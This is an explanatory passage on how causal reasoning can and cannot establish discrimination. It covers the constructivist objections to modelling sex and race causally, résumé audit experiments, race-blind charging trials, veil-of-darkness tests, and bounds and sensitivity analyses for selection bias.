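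Analysts who use causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that one mechanism could change while the others stayed the same. In the Berkeley graph, for example, someone could in principle change how sex affects department choice without changing how committees respond to sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption does not hold for social categories.

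Their main analogy is with religion. Suppose an analyst draws arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ, then asks for the direct effect of being Catholic with these held fixed. Modularity implies that if all Catholics stopped going to Mass and attended Saturday services at a synagogue instead, "Catholic" would still mean what it means now. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, just as hydrogen is part of what makes something water, so the relation is constitutive rather than causal. Mass remains part of Catholicism as a social category even though an individual Catholic can skip it.

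Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about sex. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, not a separate effect of an individual trait. If so, an analyst who changes sex while holding department choice fixed may no longer be studying sex as we know it. The objection therefore affects step 4 as well as step 5.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning one that both describes and evaluates an act, as "chivalry" does. To apply it, she argues, we need an account of what a racial category is in a particular society and a moral theory of how people in that category should be treated. She accepts that experiments with fictitious job applicants can provide evidence of discrimination. But she thinks they do so because we already believe that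 people with the same credentials should get the same response, not because they isolate the effect of race.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu has also argued that the but-for test can be circular. The result can depend on what we hold fixed, as the facts of *Bostock* showed. Suppose a man fires a female employee for rejecting his sexual advances. Her sex made no difference if we compare her with a man he is equally attracted to, but it did if we compare her with a man he is not attracted to. We can choose between these comparisons only if we have already decided whether firing someone for rejecting sexual advances counts as firing them because of sex.

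Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that we can test for discrimination by changing a signal of someone's race, such as the name on an application, while their race stays the same. In his analogy, nobody can turn a forged painting into an original, but we can list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. Being an original is different from being labelled one, even though the high value people place on originals is a social convention.

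Weinberger also answers with one of Kohler-Hausmann's own examples. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann says that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the social hierarchy behind it. Weinberger agrees that giving a commoner a cape and stick would not explain why Royals have their status, but he says it would be a good test of whether people treat Royals and commoners differently on the pavement.

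Weinberger concedes that such tests do not always make sense. After the first presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, academics commissioned a play in which a man repeated Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than they had liked the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. But people may judge the same smile differently on a man and a woman, so this reaction does not show that Clinton faced no discrimination. A fairer test might change the smile too, but it might also have to change the voice, the jokes and much else. If the list has no clear end, Weinberger says, the claim that gender caused the audience's reaction has no clear causal interpretation.

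He also agrees that choosing which signals or paths count as discrimination requires a moral judgment. On the constructivist side, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, but argues that they must rest on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment. The two sides are closer than they first appear, though the debate continues, including in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They still dispute whether, given those assumptions, a causal comparison can show that someone discriminated.

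Weinberger's answer is convincing in narrow cases. Changing "female" to "male" on a form is a definite change, and we can ask what a recruiter would have done after reading the changed form. Focusing on the signal also helps with the problem of agency, because a signal has an effect only if someone receives it. An arrow from the sex stated on a form to a hiring decision represents the act of whoever read the form or wrote the rules for processing it. The constructivist objection is much stronger for an arrow from a person's sex to their lifetime earnings, where there is no particular person whose act the arrow represents.

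One part of Weinberger's proposal seems unnecessary. He suggests that people suffer racial discrimination only if the discriminator perceives their race correctly, so a white applicant rejected because the employer believed he was Black would not count as a victim of it. Weinberger admits that this may be controversial. This requirement conflicts with the British approach to mistaken beliefs, and his test works without it, because the employer would respond to the signal the same way whether or not it was accurate.

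### The burden of proof

People who suspect discrimination often have little evidence beyond a gap between groups. According to Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), a 2018 National Academy of Sciences report on American policing acknowledged many studies of racial disparities but said there was often little quantitative data on whether race causally influenced policing.

It is sensible to treat a large gap as a reason to ask for an explanation, and to ask each side for the information it can be expected to have. If a gap were enough to prove discrimination, a firm that ignored sex could be found guilty because of who answered a survey. Requiring an accuser to rule out every possible form of selection would also be a mistake, because some pattern of selection can explain almost any gap, and almost nobody could succeed using records alone.

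An employer normally knows which criteria it used, who applied, whom it rejected at each stage, and what its managers wrote about the applicants. If it hires 20 per cent of female applicants and 30 per cent of male applicants, we can fairly ask it to produce this information and explain the difference. But it is unfair to expect it to know why people it never dealt with did not apply, unless there is evidence that its own conduct kept them away, such as complaints of harassment or advertisements aimed only at men.

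An employer that blames selection should have to do more than say that selection is possible. It should identify who is missing from the data and explain why their absence would make women look less successful than they are. For example, others can check the claim that "our competitor hired most of the experienced women that year." Likewise, an accuser who presents a direct link as proof should explain why the people in the data are comparable and why the link represents something this employer did.

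The law already divides the work similarly for indirect discrimination. The claimant shows the disadvantage, and the employer then has to justify the practice. This is reasonable because the employer chose the practice and should know what it is for. Justifying a practice is also different from disproving an accusation of prejudice.

A North Carolina court case shows how much can depend on the burden of proof. Kohler-Hausmann describes how the US Department of Justice accused the Alamance County sheriff's office of targeting Latinos. To judge whether deputies stopped too many Hispanic drivers, an expert needed to know what share of all drivers who broke traffic laws were Hispanic, including those who weren't stopped. He had two observers sit in parked cars, count violations and note which drivers looked Hispanic to them.

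In 2015 the judge excluded this evidence because the observers had used no stated standard for deciding who was Hispanic. His concern about reliability was reasonable, and the study would have been stronger if the observers had followed a written standard and the expert had measured how often they agreed. But a deputy deciding whether to stop a passing car also has to judge the driver's ethnicity by sight, so how drivers looked to an observer was relevant. After excluding the evidence, the judge ruled that the government had failed to prove its case, but this did not establish that the deputies had treated Latino drivers fairly.

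## What further evidence can tell them apart

The expert in the Alamance County case sent out observers because the sheriff's records covered only the drivers whom deputies had stopped. Separating direct discrimination from selection also requires information from outside the records. An experiment or a chance event can change what the decision-maker sees, which isolates the decision-maker's response. Data on the people missing from the records can show how selection worked. If neither is available, an analyst can calculate how strong selection would have to be to explain the gap and judge whether that is believable.

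### Changing the name on the application

Researchers who send fictitious applications can control who applies. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They randomly gave each résumé either a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the first group and 6.45 per cent of the second. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

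Because chance decided the names, the two groups had the same skills on average. The data also include every résumé, whether or not the employer replied. The selection factor in the odds-ratio identity is therefore 1, and the whole observed odds ratio of 0.65 comes from how employers responded to the names. (The researchers would have missed replies by post, since the addresses were fictitious, but personnel managers told them that employers rarely arrange interviews that way.)

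A name can suggest social class as well as race, so it is less certain what employers were responding to. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether names common among children of less educated mothers received fewer callbacks, and found little relationship. They also point out that some employers may not have noticed the names, that many Black applicants have names that do not reveal their race, and that a callback is not a job offer.

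The experiment sent at most four résumés per advertisement, so it could not show which employers discriminated. About 8 per cent of employers favoured the white-sounding names and 3 per cent favoured the African-American-sounding ones, but an employer might have called back Emily and not Lakisha by chance. To address this, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

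The gap varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one company in a list of that length. These 23 accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

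This comes close to what step 6 of the argument requires, because it connects the effect to a particular employer, but it does not identify the people responsible. The data imply only that at least 20 per cent of the jobs at the 23 companies involved discrimination, so many of the managers there may have treated everyone alike. Gaps were much smaller at companies that made their callbacks from a few central telephone numbers, which suggests that hiring procedures matter as well as individual attitudes.

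### Hiding race from prosecutors

Researchers can also hide the attribute from the decision-maker. If prosecutors cannot tell an arrested person's race, they cannot respond to it when deciding the charge, so any gap that remains must come from something else, such as whom the police arrested. If researchers choose at random which cases to mask, the difference between the gaps with and without masking is the part caused by prosecutors' response to race.

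Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, tried this in the district attorney's office of a large American county. Their software removed racial terms, names, places and descriptions such as hair colour from police reports. Prosecutors read the masked report and recorded a provisional decision, then saw the full file a day or two later and made the final one. They reviewed just over 400 cases in this way. The table gives the share of cases they finally charged, with 95 per cent intervals:

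| Arrested person | With a masked review | Without a masked review |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% (44 to 60) | 56% (53 to 59) |
| Hispanic | 68% (59 to 76) | 51% (47 to 55) |
| White | 55% (45 to 64) | 49% (46 to 52) |
| All | 57% (52 to 61) | 52% (50 to 54) |

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues conclude that masking did not substantially change charging, which fits their analysis of the office's earlier decisions. However, prosecutors charged Black people 7 percentage points more often than white people without masking, and 3 points less often with it. This 10-point change would be important if it were real, but it could easily be chance, and the study is too small to tell.

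The comparison was not fully random either, because a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the masked review. Prosecutors also made the final decision after seeing the whole file, and in about a third of the masked cases it differed from the provisional decision.

Robertson, Baughman and Wright (2019), in *Race and Class*, avoided these problems by giving 467 prosecutors invented cases in which the suspect's race and class varied at random. They found no evidence of racial bias in charging, but prosecutors may decide differently when nobody's liberty is at stake.

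A large trial with real cases would be better evidence than either study. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) proposed randomising about 49,000 cases in five offices, in a trial plan also called *Blind Justice*. They assumed that prosecutors charged Black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often than white people and that masking would remove 90 per cent of this gap. Under those assumptions, the trial would have an 81 per cent chance of detecting the change. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (September 2026) mentioned in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that they had recently concluded a randomised trial of race-blind charging, but they gave no results.

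Masking can fail if prosecutors guess what the software has removed. California now requires them to make a first charging decision from masked reports, and Walia and colleagues tested how much information about race remains after masking. They had a language model rate the clues in 1,445 police reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. Given one white and one non-white person from the same county, the predictions identified the white person 82 per cent of the time using every clue. That fell to 70 per cent without the clues that California requires offices to remove, and to 63 per cent when locations and more physical details were also removed. Predictions from basic facts such as the alleged offence were right 53 per cent of the time. If prosecutors can still infer race from masked reports, a trial that compares masked with unmasked reports will tend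 to understate the effect of race.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because hiding race from prosecutors could close the gap without removing their prejudice. Walia and colleagues suggest that prosecutors who cannot see race may assume everyone belongs to the disadvantaged group that dominates their caseload, and so treat everyone more harshly.

Hiding information other than race can make racial discrimination worse. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. An employer who cannot see an applicant's record may use race to guess at it. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that an experiment in New Jersey and New York City supported the concern that these laws encourage racial discrimination.

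### Darkness and chance assignment

Masking sometimes happens naturally. For example, officers can see a driver's face more easily in daylight than in the dark. In many places 6:30 p.m. is light in summer and dark in winter, so researchers can compare stops made in daylight and in darkness at the same time of day, when much the same people are driving home. Gaebler and colleagues cite Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) and Pierson and colleagues (2020) as examples of this approach.

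Suppose 1,000 Black drivers and 2,000 white drivers pass the police at that hour in daylight, and the same numbers pass in darkness. In daylight, officers stop 4 per cent of the Black drivers and 2 per cent of the white drivers, or 40 drivers from each group. In darkness, they stop 2.5 per cent of both groups, or 25 Black drivers and 50 white drivers. The odds that a stopped driver is Black are 1 in daylight and 0.5 in darkness. Dividing the first by the second gives 2, which matches the fact that officers are twice as likely to stop a Black driver as a white one when they can see who is driving.

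The researcher needs only the records of stops for this, because the number of drivers of each race on the road affects both odds equally and cancels in the division. The result also gives the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white, which Knox and his co-authors had to take from another study. If darkness hides race completely and officers never stop people for being white, that share is 1 − 1/2, or half of the daylight stops of Black drivers.

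The cancellation fails if the mix of drivers or the way they drive changes with the light. For example, different people may travel in summer and winter. Street lamps and distinctive cars also let officers guess a driver's race at night, which makes discrimination look smaller than it is. The test covers only the decision to stop someone, so an officer who passes it may still use force unequally afterwards.

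Researchers can also compare decision-makers who were assigned cases at random. Sloan (2019) studied a large American city where the assignment of prosecutors was as good as random with respect to their race. Prosecutors of a different race from the defendant were 5 percentage points more likely to win a conviction for a property crime, but there was no such effect for other crimes. Selection by the police cannot explain the difference, because prosecutors of each race received a similar mix of cases. However, this comparison can detect only bias that varies with the prosecutor's race. It would show no effect if Black and white prosecutors were both 10 percentage points more likely to convict Black defendants.

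### Finding the people who are missing

In the survey of promotions, the unknowns are the chances of replying. The payroll would settle the question at once if it recorded every employee's sex and whether the firm had promoted them. A headcount alone would not, because what separates the four worlds is what happened to the people who did not reply:

| World | Effect of being a woman | Promotion rate, men who did not reply | Promotion rate, women who did not reply |
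|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | −20 points | 60% | 40% |
| (ii) | none | 40% | 60% |
| (iii) | −10 points | 50% | 50% |
| (iv) | +20 points | 10% | 90% |

The association could pick 100 men and 100 women at random from the non-repliers and telephone them until nearly all had answered. Samples of that size would easily distinguish world (i) from world (ii), where the gap is reversed. Stopping the calls earlier would repeat the original selection on a smaller scale.

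When selection comes before the decision, the missing people have no outcomes to report because nobody made a decision about them. An admissions researcher would need data on the qualifications of everyone eligible to apply. A researcher studying the police would need a record of the civilians whom officers saw but didn't stop, including what those civilians were doing. Poor substitutes for such data leave a lot of uncertainty, as in the survey-based estimates of the causal risk ratio in New York.

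### How strong selection would have to be

Often nobody can reach the missing people. We can still ask what must have happened if the firm ignored sex. Selection would then have to supply the whole odds ratio of 4/9:

[s(1, 1) / s(1, 0)] / [s(0, 1) / s(0, 0)] = 4/9.

In world (ii), promotion multiplies a woman's chance of replying by 2/3 and a man's by 3/2, so the ratio of the two effects is 4/9. If promotion made no difference to men's replies, women who missed out would have to be 2.25 times as likely to reply as promoted women to give the same ratio. Any combination of effects that gives this ratio must raise or lower the chance of replying by a factor of at least 1.5 for at least one sex.

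That is believable for a voluntary survey on a sensitive subject, when half the staff did not reply. It is harder to explain why promotion would encourage men to reply and discourage women. Payroll records list people whether or not the firm promoted them, so it is hard to think of a similar pattern of selection there.

Selection that works through a cause of the outcome has to be even stronger to produce the same gap. In the earlier example, the graduate programme admitted 80 per cent of well-qualified applicants and 20 per cent of the rest. To produce a 60/40 gap there, well-qualified men had to be twice as likely to apply as other men, and well-qualified women half as likely as other women. If the programme had admitted 60 per cent of the well qualified and 40 per cent of the rest, the same gap would have required every male applicant to be well qualified and no female applicant to be.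 At a fair programme, selection on qualifications can never create a gap between men and women wider than the gap in admission rates between well-qualified applicants and the rest.

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for a range of assumptions. Let Γ be the largest factor by which promotion could raise or lower either sex's chance of replying. Men's true odds of promotion then lie between 1.5/Γ and 1.5 × Γ, and women's between (2/3)/Γ and (2/3) × Γ. Converted to rates, these give:

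| Γ | True promotion rate, men | True promotion rate, women | Effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| 1.2 | 56 to 64% | 36 to 44% | −29 to −11 points |
| 1.5 | 50 to 69% | 31 to 50% | −38 to 0 points |
| 2 | 43 to 75% | 25 to 57% | −50 to +14 points |

Anyone who thinks Γ is at most 1.2 should conclude that the firm disadvantages women, while someone who thinks it might be 2 should not draw a conclusion either way. The replies can't show who is right, but the table makes clear that the two disagree about the size of Γ.

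A headcount of each sex gives the response rate, which bounds the true promotion rates without any assumption about why people reply. Suppose 95 per cent of each sex replied. The promoted men who replied make up 57 per cent of all men, so the true rate for men is between 57 and 62 per cent, depending on the 5 per cent who are missing. For women it is between 38 and 43 per cent, so the firm must have promoted men at a rate at least 14 percentage points higher. With a response rate of 50 per cent, the ranges are 30 to 80 per cent for men and 20 to 70 per cent for women, and the firm may have promoted both at the same rate. The ranges stop overlapping once more than five-sixths of each sex reply.

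Analysts with many variables use the same logic. Gaebler and colleagues compared possible missing factors with recorded ones, such as criminal history. They measured each factor's influence by its partial R², the share of previously unexplained variation that it accounts for. If adding a variable raises the explained share from 40 to 46 per cent, its partial R² is 6/60, or 10 per cent. A missing factor can distort the estimate for race only if it helps to explain both race and the charging decision. One as influential as the district of the alleged incident could reverse the estimate's sign.

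More data of the same kind will not reduce such a range to a single value. As the sample grows, the interval that Rho and colleagues calculate for a fairness measure shrinks towards the full set of values that fit the data and the assumptions, which may still be wide. If that set includes both zero and other values, the appropriate verdict is "unidentifiable", as Bhadane and colleagues recommend. The same verdict was appropriate for the inequality test on the Berkeley data.

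### What a test at one stage leaves out

Experiments avoid much of this uncertainty, but they measure only how the participating decision-makers respond at the stage where the researcher intervened. Suppose a firm hires 20 per cent of the women who apply and 30 per cent of the men, and an experiment shows that the recruiter's reaction to women's names accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points between them. The recruiter discriminates, but most of the disparity comes from elsewhere, such as the interviews or the mix of people who apply. An experiment could also find no discrimination by a recruiter whose firm advertises its jobs only to men. It would miss the effect of the advertising because the researcher, who already knows about the jobs, submits the fictitious applications.

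The study of charging decisions had the same limit, and Gaebler and colleagues add that no stage is the natural starting point. The arrest followed an officer's decision to stop someone, which followed a decision about where the officer would patrol. Lu and Mungan (2026) argue in *Contagious Discrimination* that biased policing, charging and sentencing can also interact, even when courtrooms follow race-blind rules.

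A result from one place may not hold elsewhere. According to Gaebler and colleagues, Rehavi and Starr studied nearly 40,000 people in the federal system and traced much of the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants to prosecutors' charging decisions. But several studies of other prosecutors found little or no bias.

Real applicants, unlike fictitious ones, also choose where to apply. Kline and colleagues note that if only a minority of firms discriminate, workers may be able to avoid them. The average gap in an experiment could then be larger than the gap real Black applicants face. Hiring records at the worst firms could also understate their discrimination, if only exceptionally strong Black applicants still applied there.

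Many decisions cannot be studied with experiments. Researchers cannot present a fictitious employee to a promotion committee that knows its staff, or a fictitious civilian to a police officer on patrol.

### Four questions about a claimed disparity

It helps to take the following questions in order, because the answer to each affects what the later ones mean.

1. *Who is in the data?* The first thing to find out is who is missing and how many of them there are. They may be people who never applied, drivers whom officers let pass, or employees who ignored a survey. If the data cover nearly everyone, selection can explain only a small gap.
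2. *Who put them there?* It may have been the decider, an earlier official, the people themselves or the researcher. Once we know, we can judge whether selection is likely to have been strong enough to explain the gap.
3. *Which effect does the claim concern?* It could be a total effect or a direct one, and it could apply to everyone or only to the people in the data. The choice can change the size of the effect a great deal, as it did in the example of assault and jaywalking.
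4. *Whose decision was it?* The claim should name a person or an organisation, a stage, and what the decider could see at the time. An experiment with résumés can support a claim about the employers who received them, and a comparison of stops before and after dark can support one about officers choosing whom to stop. To accuse anyone else, we need evidence about what that person or organisation did.
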